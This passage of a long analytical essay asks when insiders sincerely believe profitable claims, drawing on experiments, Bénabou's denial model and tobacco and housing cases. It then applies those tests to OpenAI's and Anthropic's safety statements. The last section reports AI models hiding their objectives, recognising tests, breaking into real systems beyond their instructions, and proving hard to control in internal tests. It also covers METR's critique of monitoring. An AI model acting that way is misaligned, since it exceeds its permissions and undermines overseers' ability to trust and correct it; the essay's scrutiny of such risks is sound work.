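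So volume pay clearly changed the officers' lending decisions, but it may not have changed their beliefs about the loans. An officer who earns 20 rupees for every approval can approve a loan while still believing it is bad. Beliefs also had little time to develop, because an officer could face a different pay scheme in the next session. And nobody paid the officers for accurate ratings, so a careless officer lost nothing by giving a generous one.

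The study provides little evidence about selection. It could not show whether optimists are more likely to become loan officers. Officers who scored as more optimistic on a personality test did not respond more strongly to pay, but only 64 officers took it.

### Debaters who had to argue a side

Advocates seem to persuade themselves more readily. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 people at four international debating competitions. Organisers at such competitions randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Because the debaters did not choose their positions, any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment or from chance.

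Just before each debate, Schwardmann and colleagues asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. The matching statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people surveyed in 2018 saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. A debater arguing against free movement would have wanted this to be true.

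The debaters had a reason to answer honestly, because accuracy raised their chance of a cash prize:

chance of winning = 1 − (outcome − report)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a debater thinks a statement is 60 per cent likely to be true. If she reports 0.6, her chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 76 per cent. If she exaggerates and reports 0.8, it falls to 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 72 per cent.

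Before the organisers announced the motions, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side favouring the facts that helped it. Debaters also estimated how likely the side supporting the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. The two sides' estimates differed by about 6 points. Before the debate, the sides did not differ significantly in how they divided money between two charities, one of them connected to the motion.

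Hearing the opposing case for an hour did little to close these gaps, which were still about 5 points on the facts and 8 on who would win. At the two online competitions, the researchers varied the prize between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not reduce the bias about facts, and any reduction in the bias about winning was too small to distinguish from chance. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as biased about which side would win.

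These shifts are small. If both sides moved equally, a debater who would otherwise have put a statement at 50 per cent put it at about 53.5 or 46.5. A shift of that size would not lead someone who expects a housing crash to buy a second home. But the debaters got a new assignment in each round, while an insider may argue the same side for years. The experiment can't show whether the effect builds up over a career or soon levels off.

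The debate study also does not show that money causes the bias. The debaters wanted to win, but they had also spent 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this preparation explained part of the effect. A press officer on a fixed salary might come to believe her company's claims in the same way, by looking for arguments that support them.

### Whether money matters or the role is enough

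Some experiments have varied the money more directly. In *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), Schwardmann and van der Weele summarise one in which people took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done. Some knew beforehand that they could earn money by convincing others that they had scored highly. Schwardmann and colleagues report that, in a sample of 688, this group was about 6 percentage points more confident than the rest. The experimenters also manipulated people's confidence and found that greater confidence made them more persuasive. A salesman may therefore profit from believing his own pitch, which gives him a motive for belief that a back-office loan officer lacks.

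Schwardmann and colleagues' comparison of earlier work also includes a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche. Advisers who could earn a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. The Canadian advisers also bought the funds they sold, but in this experiment the commission came first and the experimenters decided who was offered it. The sample was only 99 people, and some of them may have wanted to look consistent.

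The timing of a reward can help distinguish self-deception from simple dishonesty. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues told some advisers about their commission before they evaluated two investments, and told others afterwards. An adviser who knowingly gave bad advice for money would do so in either case. But learning about the commission first changed the advisers' beliefs about the investments, which suggests that it affected how they read the information. Schwardmann and colleagues put the difference between the two groups at about 34 percentage points in the share of advisers who thought the client would prefer the investment that paid the commission. The advisers were not paid for accurate answers to this question, so the figure may be too high.

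Gneezy and colleagues also found that advisers kept giving biased advice when they had even a minimal justification for it, but stopped when the researchers removed every justification.

Other evidence suggests that a role can shift beliefs even when people aren't paid for taking a side. Moore and colleagues found that the way agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations of a company. They then ran another experiment with 112 new participants, in which every agent earned a fixed $9 however the negotiation ended. Sellers' agents still privately valued the company at $16.5 million on average, compared with $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased (about $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

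The agents were also overconfident in their private valuations. Each could bet that his valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts'. In all, 57 per cent took the bet, but only 25 per cent of the valuations were that close.

Moore and colleagues' experiment with professional auditors is closer to real work, but its results are less clear. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts more often than those who imagined working for an investor. But when they worked out the right accounting themselves, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The auditors may have been more biased when approving someone else's figures, which is most of an auditor's real job, than when producing their own.

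Money can also shift beliefs when people have nobody to persuade. Bénabou cites a 2011 experiment in which Mayraz told some people they would gain if a price rose and others they would gain if it fell. Their predictions leaned towards the outcome that would pay them more, even though he rewarded accuracy. A homeowner asked to predict house prices is in a similar position.

The experiments show fairly consistently that arguing for a side changes what people believe, but their results on money are mixed. Chance may explain some of the conflict, and so may journals' tendency to prefer large effects. The effects in the debating study were only about 21 per cent as large as the average in earlier laboratory work. Other researchers exactly repeated a well-known 1995 bargaining experiment and found about half the original effect.

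### When a reward should turn into a belief

A person can take a reward without believing the convenient claim, as the loan officers apparently did. Economists have tried to work out when he would come to believe it as well. George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model in 1982 about workers in dangerous jobs. In their model, a man who takes a job at a chemical plant comes to believe the plant is safe if the relief from daily fear outweighs the harm from extra accidents. He then sees no reason to buy better safety equipment when it becomes available. Akerlof and Dickens argued that safety laws could therefore leave such workers better off.

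Bénabou extends this kind of reasoning to groups. In his model, events happen in the following order.

1. Everyone in a firm sees the same news about its main project, which may be good or bad.
2. Each person either faces bad news or ignores it, for example by explaining it away or putting it out of his mind.
3. Each person decides whether to keep investing in the project.
4. While they wait, people enjoy the gains they expect and dread the losses they expect. Economists call these anticipatory feelings.
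5. The results arrive, and each person's result depends partly on his own decision and partly on everyone else's.

In Bénabou's model, everyone has seen the same news, so nobody copies colleagues in the belief that they know something more, and nobody gets a bonus for agreeing with the boss. Bénabou left out both motives to show that denial could spread without them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical small mortgage firm with four partners, each partner will gain $2 million in good times and lose $1 million in bad times if they all keep buying loans. They get good news nine times out of ten. Each partner's result depends 30 per cent on his own purchases and 70 per cent on the other three partners' purchases. Continuing to buy takes work that he values at $0.3 million. While he waits, he feels 28 cents' worth of pleasant anticipation for each dollar he expects to gain and 28 cents' worth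 of dread for each dollar he expects to lose.

Now bad news arrives. If all four partners face it, they stop buying, and each ends with zero.

If one partner ignores the news while the others face it, he spends $0.3 million on work and later loses another $0.3 million on his own purchases. In the meantime, he believes that times are good and that everyone is buying, so he enjoys anticipation worth $0.56 million (0.28 × 2). He ends up $0.04 million worse off than if he had faced the news.

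If the other three ignore the news and he accepts it, he does not buy, but their purchases cost him $0.7 million. Knowing that the loss is coming adds 0.28 × 0.7, or about $0.2 million, of dread, so his total is −$0.9 million.

If all four ignore the news, he spends $0.3 million on work and later loses the full $1 million. While he waits, he puts the chance of good times at only 90 per cent, because he knows that people like him tend to overlook bad news. His anticipation is worth 0.28 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1), or about $0.48 million, which brings his total to −$0.82 million.

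| | The others face the news | The others ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| He faces the news | 0 | −$0.90 million |
| He ignores it | −$0.04 million | −$0.82 million |

His best choice is to do whatever the others do. Their purchases cost him $0.7 million either way, but he dreads that loss in advance only if he faces the news. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The same four people, with the same news and the same pay, could all face the news or all deny it.

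The partners are much worse off if they are all in denial than if they are all realistic. Denial even makes good times slightly worse, because a partner who remembers no bad news can't be sure there was none. But once the others are in denial, no single partner gains by facing the truth alone, and he may resent anyone who makes him do so.

Denial spreads only when other people's optimism does harm. If a lender's loans would still earn a modest profit in bad times, his partners' enthusiasm would help him, and he would find bad news easier to face. Bénabou gives the example of a bank that makes ordinary mortgages during a mild recession.

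Housing also encourages denial because people already own a lot of it and cannot sell quickly. Suppose a builder has ten unfinished houses and could start another. In a weak market, each will sell for $180,000 if other builders stop and $150,000 if they carry on. If optimism keeps the others building, the eleventh house is a worse investment by $30,000, which is a reason for caution. But their building also adds $300,000 to the loss he would have to admit on the ten he already has. If that prospect is unpleasant enough, he will join them in believing that the market is strong.

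A similar process can spread wilful blindness. In another version of the model, people accept what they learn but can choose to remain uninformed. When colleagues' ignorance exposes someone to larger risks, learning about his own situation becomes more frightening, so he may prefer not to find out.

### What changes the answer

Small changes to the example show which conditions matter.

Suppose the results take longer to arrive, so that each later stage counts for only 80 per cent as much as the one before it. Ignoring the bad news then becomes slightly better than facing it, even for a partner whose colleagues all face it, because the pleasure of expecting a gain comes sooner than the loss. A longer wait also gives him more time to enjoy his hopes.

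**How clear the evidence is.** Bénabou allows for denial to take effort, such as suppressing a thought or avoiding certain people. Clearer evidence presumably takes more effort to explain away. If that effort is equivalent to a $0.1 million loss for a partner in the original example, his total when everyone ignores the news falls from −$0.82 million to −$0.92 million. He would then do better to face the news, and collective denial would break down. This fits Gneezy and colleagues' finding that biased advice stopped once advisers had no excuse left.

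Suppose the firm can pass all its bad-times losses to investors, so the partners neither gain nor lose on their purchases. A partner who ignores the news while his colleagues face it still wastes $0.3 million of work, but he enjoys anticipation worth $0.56 million, so he comes out ahead. Passing on the losses reduces what he loses through false hope. It also makes false hope less likely to spread from his colleagues to him, since their mistakes no longer hurt him.

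The result is different again if the firm earns its fees in good times and bad. If a cigarette company can sell just as many cigarettes whether or not they cause cancer, its executives have little financial reason to deceive themselves, because they can know the truth and still get paid. They may also want to believe that they are not killing anyone, but this example leaves out that powerful motive.

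It matters whether the people who know a claim is false are the ones who make it publicly. In a real company, a scientist may know that a claim is false while a press officer sincerely repeats it, so nobody has to lie or deceive himself. If the scientist had to make the claim publicly, he would have to do one or the other. Bénabou's basic model does not cover this situation, because everyone in it sees the same news.

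His version for hierarchies predicts that employees will follow their leaders into denial when the leaders' mistakes can hurt them badly. That prediction fits poorly with Philip Morris and Exxon, where scientists kept accepting evidence that their leaders publicly denied or questioned. Perhaps the scientists had less to lose from their leaders' mistakes, or cared more about what scientists elsewhere thought.

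### How the cases compare

The table applies these conditions to claims from the earlier cases.

| Claim | Who bears the loss | Evidence at the time | When the answer comes | Who knows and who speaks | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices will hold up (2005) | Bankers and outsiders | Ambiguous | Within a few years | Insiders know little more than the public | Most insiders believed it |
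| The loans match their descriptions (2006) | Mainly investors | Clear to anyone who checked | Already in the files | Often the same firm, sometimes the same person | Some sellers knew it was false |
| Cigarettes are not injurious (1954) | Mainly smokers | Disputed | About ten years later | Scientists know, executives speak | Executives may have believed it |
| Cigarettes are not injurious (1970s) | Mainly smokers | Clear | Already settled | Scientists have told some executives | Executives knew or avoided finding out |
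| Warming will not be severe (about 2010) | Everyone, mostly later | Ambiguous | Over decades | Scientists brief executives, who speak | Executives' doubts were probably sincere but motivated |
| Internet shares deserve high ratings (2000) | Clients, and analysts who own such shares | Ambiguous | Within a year or two | The same person | Some analysts did not believe it by that summer |

House prices fit the model best. Bankers' homes, shares and jobs depended on other people's decisions, and the bankers could not easily sell everything at once. Bénabou notes that employees still held about 30 per cent of Bear Stearns' shares on its last day. They presumably knew how to protect themselves against a fall in the share price. But extrapolation and shared bad information could produce the same record, and the model does not rule them out.

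Deception about individual loans is also unsurprising under these conditions. A second mortgage either appears in the file or does not, so a trader who has read the file has little room for wishful thinking. He also earns his fee whether or not he believes the description.

The tobacco case suggests that insiders' sincerity depends more on how clear the evidence is than on who bears the loss. Sincere belief was plausible in 1954 and much less so twenty years later. Smokers bore most of the harm in both periods, but the scientific evidence had become clearer by the second.

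The oil case partly fits. Exxon leaders' private doubts seem to have been mainly about questions that were open to argument and would take decades to settle. Bénabou lists global warming among the problems most likely to produce collective delusion, because nobody can escape the consequences and one person can do little about them. By that reasoning, many people with no connection to oil should also be in denial, so the theory does not show that Exxon's profits caused its leaders' doubts.

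The dot-com analysts are the clearest exception. Henry Blodget's emails ridiculed companies that his bank was recommending, even though he worked under conditions close to those that seem to have produced sincere optimism about housing. Nobody could measure the value of the new technology, and by his own account he had a lot of his own money in technology shares. He also had to persuade investors, which the debating study suggests should have made him more of a believer.

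Before anyone read the emails, the conditions suggested that Merrill's analysts would believe their own ratings. There are several possible explanations for why they didn't, and any of them could be right, but someone would look for them only after reading the emails. The emails came after the market peaked, so the evidence may no longer have been ambiguous. Merrill's banking fees did not depend on whether a company was any good, so the analysts may not have needed to believe in it. A written rating may also require less conviction than a speech.

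Five of the six rows roughly fit the theory if ambiguous evidence leads to belief and clear evidence leads to lying or avoidance. That isn't much of a success. If each row had an even chance of fitting, at least five would fit by luck

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64, or about 11 per cent of the time.

The real chance is higher, because housing and tobacco each account for two rows and anyone filling in the table already knows how the cases ended. The word "ambiguous" also leaves room for judgment. Someone who thought the 1954 executives were lying could argue that the evidence against cigarettes was already clear. All these industries became famous because something went wrong, and the table includes no industry whose insiders made a profitable claim that turned out to be true.

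Bénabou's model is also hard to refute with cases like these, because in it the same conditions can produce either realism or denial. When he published it, he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies and official investigations for that part of his argument.

A fairer test would start with industries whose private records are still closed. One group of researchers would write down who bears the loss, how clear the evidence is, how soon the answer will come and who knows it, then use those conditions to predict whether the insiders believe what they say. When a lawsuit or an archive opened the files, a second group who had not seen the predictions would judge what the insiders had believed. With 20 or 30 industries, including some whose optimism proved justified, the test would have a real chance of showing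 that these conditions don't predict belief.

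## Apply the tests to AI developers: what they say and write

Most of what AI developers write in private is still secret, so nobody can compare it with their public words as thoroughly as Judge Kessler did for cigarette makers. Some of it has come out through a lawsuit, a share offering, outside reviews and employees who talk to reporters. Nearly all of it concerns two American companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of a rival, Claude).

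AI industry leaders talk openly about catastrophe risk, the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026). By contrast, Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris told television viewers in 1971 that cigarettes posed no danger even to pregnant women.

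The claim that AI is harmless is therefore not the one to test. These companies' profitable claims are narrower.

| Claim | How a company has put it | Who might reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Our safeguards are adequate | Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour as low in August 2026 | Customers, and regulators who leave the company alone |
| We are safer than our rivals | Anthropic tells investors that its legal structure reflects a commitment to safety | Customers, recruits and lawmakers |
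| Building AI is better than abstaining | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI | Investors, and employees with doubts |
| The investment will pay | Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing | Investors and lenders |

A person can believe one of these and doubt another. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI much more capable than people, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

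### Whether warnings pay too

AI developers might profit from pessimism as well as optimism. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour established companies, Axios reports. Saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that for five years talk of extinction did Anthropic very little harm and helped it stand out from competitors. If the critics are right, insiders may be less worried in private than they sound in public, which is the reverse of the tobacco case.

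Warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* points out that if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts could decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a wider purpose. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes the September statements by Anthropic's staff as shocking, which is publicity few companies would want.

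Anthropic's share offering provides a rough test of whether investors prefer optimism or warnings about AI. On 26 October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the document that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If talk of extinction raised the share price, Anthropic should have made it central to the filing, so its choice suggests that it expected investors to prefer optimism. The founders did mention danger in a letter to investors, which said they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

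A warning that AI is dangerous and that responsible people must therefore build it may well attract money, but an admission that a company's own monitoring misses things probably doesn't. Hubinger's September post contains both kinds of statement. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which a cynic could call advertising. The cynic would find it harder to explain why a company that sells itself on safety would want its head of alignment science to say it has no plan.

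### How much a risk factor reveals

Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages (28 per cent) to risk factors, the things that could hurt shareholders, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The rocket and AI company SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15 per cent. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern.

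Risk factors are nevertheless weak evidence of what executives believe. An investor who has read a warning will find it harder to sue later, so lawyers list dangers whether or not their clients worry about them. Suppose 95 per cent of AI companies that privately feared a catastrophe would include this warning, as would 80 per cent of those that thought the danger remote. The likelihood ratio is then 95/80, or about 1.2, so a reader who had put the probability that the company is afraid at 50 per cent would raise it only to 54 per cent. The word "could" is also as accurate for a chance of one in a thousand as for one in four. And after Hubinger and others had posted their fears online in September, Anthropic could hardly have left the subject out.

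The specific admissions are more useful. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". It also conceded that its models' abilities might improve faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Vaguer language could have protected the company, so these sentences probably reflect something engineers told the lawyers.

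Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic covers the dangers to shareholders but writes little about the dangers to everyone else. He proposes a second prospectus for the public. The law does make companies write for investors, which can lead to odd warnings. For example, Anthropic told investors that if its safety measures lagged behind its models, the resulting accidents could adversely affect its business.

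### What Anthropic claims about its safeguards

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are easier to test because they argue for numbered claims. Many of these claims concern misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

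Ten months later, in August, the company was less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still called it "very unlikely" that a model had a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, but it raised the overall rating for this kind of risk from very low to low. The company also listed ways it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. Although a rating of "low" is still reassuring, a company that cared only about reassurance would have had little reason to raise it.

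METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They thought the report's evidence was too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

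The tobacco method is used to find gaps like this one, where the private and public documents have the same source, date and subject, but the public one gives a more favourable impression. But Anthropic had shown METR the examples, and it removed nothing from the review, though it had the right to veto it or remove any part. Tobacco company lawyers, by contrast, used their power over research to steer scientists away from unwelcome findings.

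METR's other reviews concern the risk that automated research by AI systems will speed up the development of more powerful AI until people can't keep control. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 edition. The reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August edition. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

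Anthropic was less open about the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. A company would give that reason whether it was protecting trade secrets or hiding bad news. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence it had to leave out.

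METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. Releasing that evidence might therefore not reveal what the company knew. A due diligence report on a mortgage is much easier to interpret, because it records whether the loan met the lender's standards.

### Failures the company had not noticed

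Some of Anthropic's inaccurate claims seem to have come from ignorance. The company disclosed in August that its classifiers, automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for some chemical and biological risks. It was presumably sincere but wrong when it gave the original rating.

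An investigator can test for wilful blindness at Anthropic by asking how hard the company looked for a group of security incidents. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. In August, staff assembling material for METR came across transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident.

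Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and the company found no other case as severe. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would not have ordered that search. Still, Anthropic found the fourth incident only because an outsider was going to look at the records, and the wider search relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models.

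The August report contains other embarrassing admissions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among others, a production training run in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour, and a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures are good evidence that the company doesn't hide everything embarrassing, but they can't show whether it hides the worst things.

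If a developer shelved a finished model because it failed the developer's own safety tests, that would be better evidence than any statement that the developer takes its tests seriously. It would be weaker evidence that the developer fears catastrophe, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions would also be bad for business.

### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The trial in the spring of 2026 put private papers and sworn testimony on the public record. An advisory jury found in May that Musk had sued too late and the judge agreed, as Michigan Public reported, so neither ruled on his main accusations.

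Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to safeguards. According to Futurism, she said Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She also said he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*).

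Murati testified under oath about conversations she had taken part in. Her account still does not show that Altman lied about the safety board, because he may have misunderstood the lawyers. It also does not show that he thought the model was dangerous, since an executive who wants to skip a review may be quite sure that the product would pass.

Another witness, the former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think that model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to follow its safety procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful. If OpenAI was telling the public at the time that the board reviewed every model before release, her testimony would contradict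 it, but an investigator would need the dated public statement to check.

The trial also produced the private journal of Greg Brockman, another co-founder. He testified that OpenAI's mission was his top priority, but he had written notes in the journal about the best way to get a billion dollars for himself, according to Local News Matters. The journal is evidence that he wanted money. He could still have believed in the mission, and wanting money would have given him a reason to keep believing in it.

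Like the tobacco archive, this record is biased toward damaging material because one side's lawyers went looking for it, and here the plaintiff was also a competitor. The record also contains little about catastrophe risk, because that was not the subject of the trial. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

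### What employees say

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

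Coxon's remark is the most direct allegation that AI executives are more afraid in private than they say in public. He did not name or quote the executives, so nobody can check it. The gap can't be very wide for Amodei, since he has publicly put the chance of doom at up to 25 per cent, but it might be wider for executives who have never given a number.

Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed it was safe to release their strongest internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

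More than two dozen people are too many to dismiss as a few malcontents, but they don't show how common their view is. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them and 3 per cent held it, a determined reporter could find two dozen among those 300. She could find the same number if 60 per cent held it. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who think things are going reasonably well.

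This does not prove deception, because the employees doubted models that the companies had not released, and a company that holds a model back is not claiming that it is safe. If a company released such a model unchanged and called its safeguards adequate, the staff's earlier doubts would become evidence against that statement, just as Helmut Wakeham's 1969 information on pregnancy became evidence against what Cullman said in his interview.

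The companies' replies did not amount to denials. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the hardest safety work lay ahead, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Both companies had reason to sound responsible, and saying they might slow down did not commit them to doing so.

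Marks thought concern about the risks rose with seniority, but several employees of AI companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both accounts could be right if Marks had senior researchers in mind and the employees meant the people who run the business. That would resemble Exxon, where scientists and leaders read the same evidence differently. "The company believes" would then be as unhelpful a phrase as "the bank knew", because people within the company would believe different things.

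### Being safer than the others

Insiders know a great deal about their own company's safeguards but much less about a competitor's, so they have less of an advantage over the public when comparing the two. Campbell agreed under questioning that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, and sensibly called this her "speculative opinion".

Anthropic rests part of its claim on its legal structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that has the power to choose a majority of the board and whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

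Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reported that President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. This is decent evidence that Anthropic sincerely objects to those two uses, but it has little bearing on whether its safeguards against misalignment are better than OpenAI's.

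### Building as the lesser evil

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports Coxon's explanation for why people who think AI might kill everyone keep building it. He said researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake.

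The reasoning can be sincere. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 17 per cent if her company drops out and leaves the field to less careful rivals, and 15 per cent if it stays and spreads better safety methods. She considers the risk terrible either way but concludes that building lowers it by 2 percentage points. But if the company's presence also makes its rivals hurry, and this adds 4 points, the risk if it stays is 19 per cent and the company should drop out.

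Nobody can observe any of these numbers. The choice depends on a small difference between two futures, only one of which will happen, and people who reach the convenient answer earn a salary. Of all the developers' claims, this one leaves the most room for motivated belief, and lies about it are nearly impossible to detect.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman made the case for a for-profit company at the trial. His argument has a similar weakness. He may well be right that donors would never have given enough money, but a financial incentive could lead someone to believe the other part of the argument, that OpenAI therefore had to build powerful AI.

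Anthropic's leaders have argued for slowing the whole industry, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down on its own. He adds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. An executive who fears a race but won't quit unless his rivals do may be reasoning correctly. An investigator should ask what evidence would make him stop, and whether he put that answer in writing before any such evidence arrived.

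### Whether the investment will pay

The financial claim is the most ordinary of these and the closest to the housing case. Anthropic has made about $750 billion in computing commitments, according to Mills, and had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate the commitments equal

750 / (4 × 16.8) ≈ 11 years of revenue.

But revenue had grown 45 per cent in three months. Two more quarters at that rate would bring the figure down to about five years, so whether the commitments look reckless or prudent depends on how long one expects the growth to last. Bankers faced a similar question in 2005 about how long house prices would keep rising.

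Anthropic warned investors that it might overestimate demand and have to pay for equipment it doesn't need, while its customers could cut back fairly quickly. It would be useful to see the private demand forecast that managers relied on when they signed the equipment contracts. If it was much lower than what they told investors, that would be evidence of deception.

### Three ways to read the record

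AI developers could resemble the mortgage managers, who were wrong but seem to have been sincere. The unnoticed classifier gap and the missed transcripts fit this reading. So does the complaint that executives have lost touch, which implies that they are mistaken rather than lying. Hubinger has a similar view. He vouches for Anthropic's intentions but doubts that it is on track.

AI developers could instead resemble the tobacco companies of the 1970s, which knew more than they said publicly. The best evidence for this is Coxon's remark about softened language, the examples missing from the public risk report and Murati's testimony. Some of Mills's sources also fear that executives will choose profit over safety, though that is a prediction about what the executives will do. But even Coxon does not accuse the companies of promising safety they know is absent, and nothing so far matches what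 Wakeham wrote to Cullman.

Or the AI industry may differ from both, because its disagreements are public and its evidence is unsettled. Hubinger and Marks stated their fears under their own names while working at Anthropic. Wakeham could hardly have said publicly in 1971 that cigarettes might kill millions and kept his job at Philip Morris. METR comes closest to this view, since it describes evidence that both its own staff and Anthropic's struggle to interpret.

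Open disagreement best fits the record on catastrophe risk. Anthropic's claims about its safeguards look mostly sincere, though it disclosed some things selectively, which METR was able to report. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner and consists largely of testimony about whether people followed procedures, so it is too early to choose an explanation.

### The documents that are missing

The most valuable missing papers are dated records of release decisions, showing which tests a model failed, who objected, who overruled them and what the company announced afterwards. Mills's sources describe such arguments only in general terms. With these records, an investigator could compare each release announcement with what the company knew at the time, as Kessler did with Cullman's interview.

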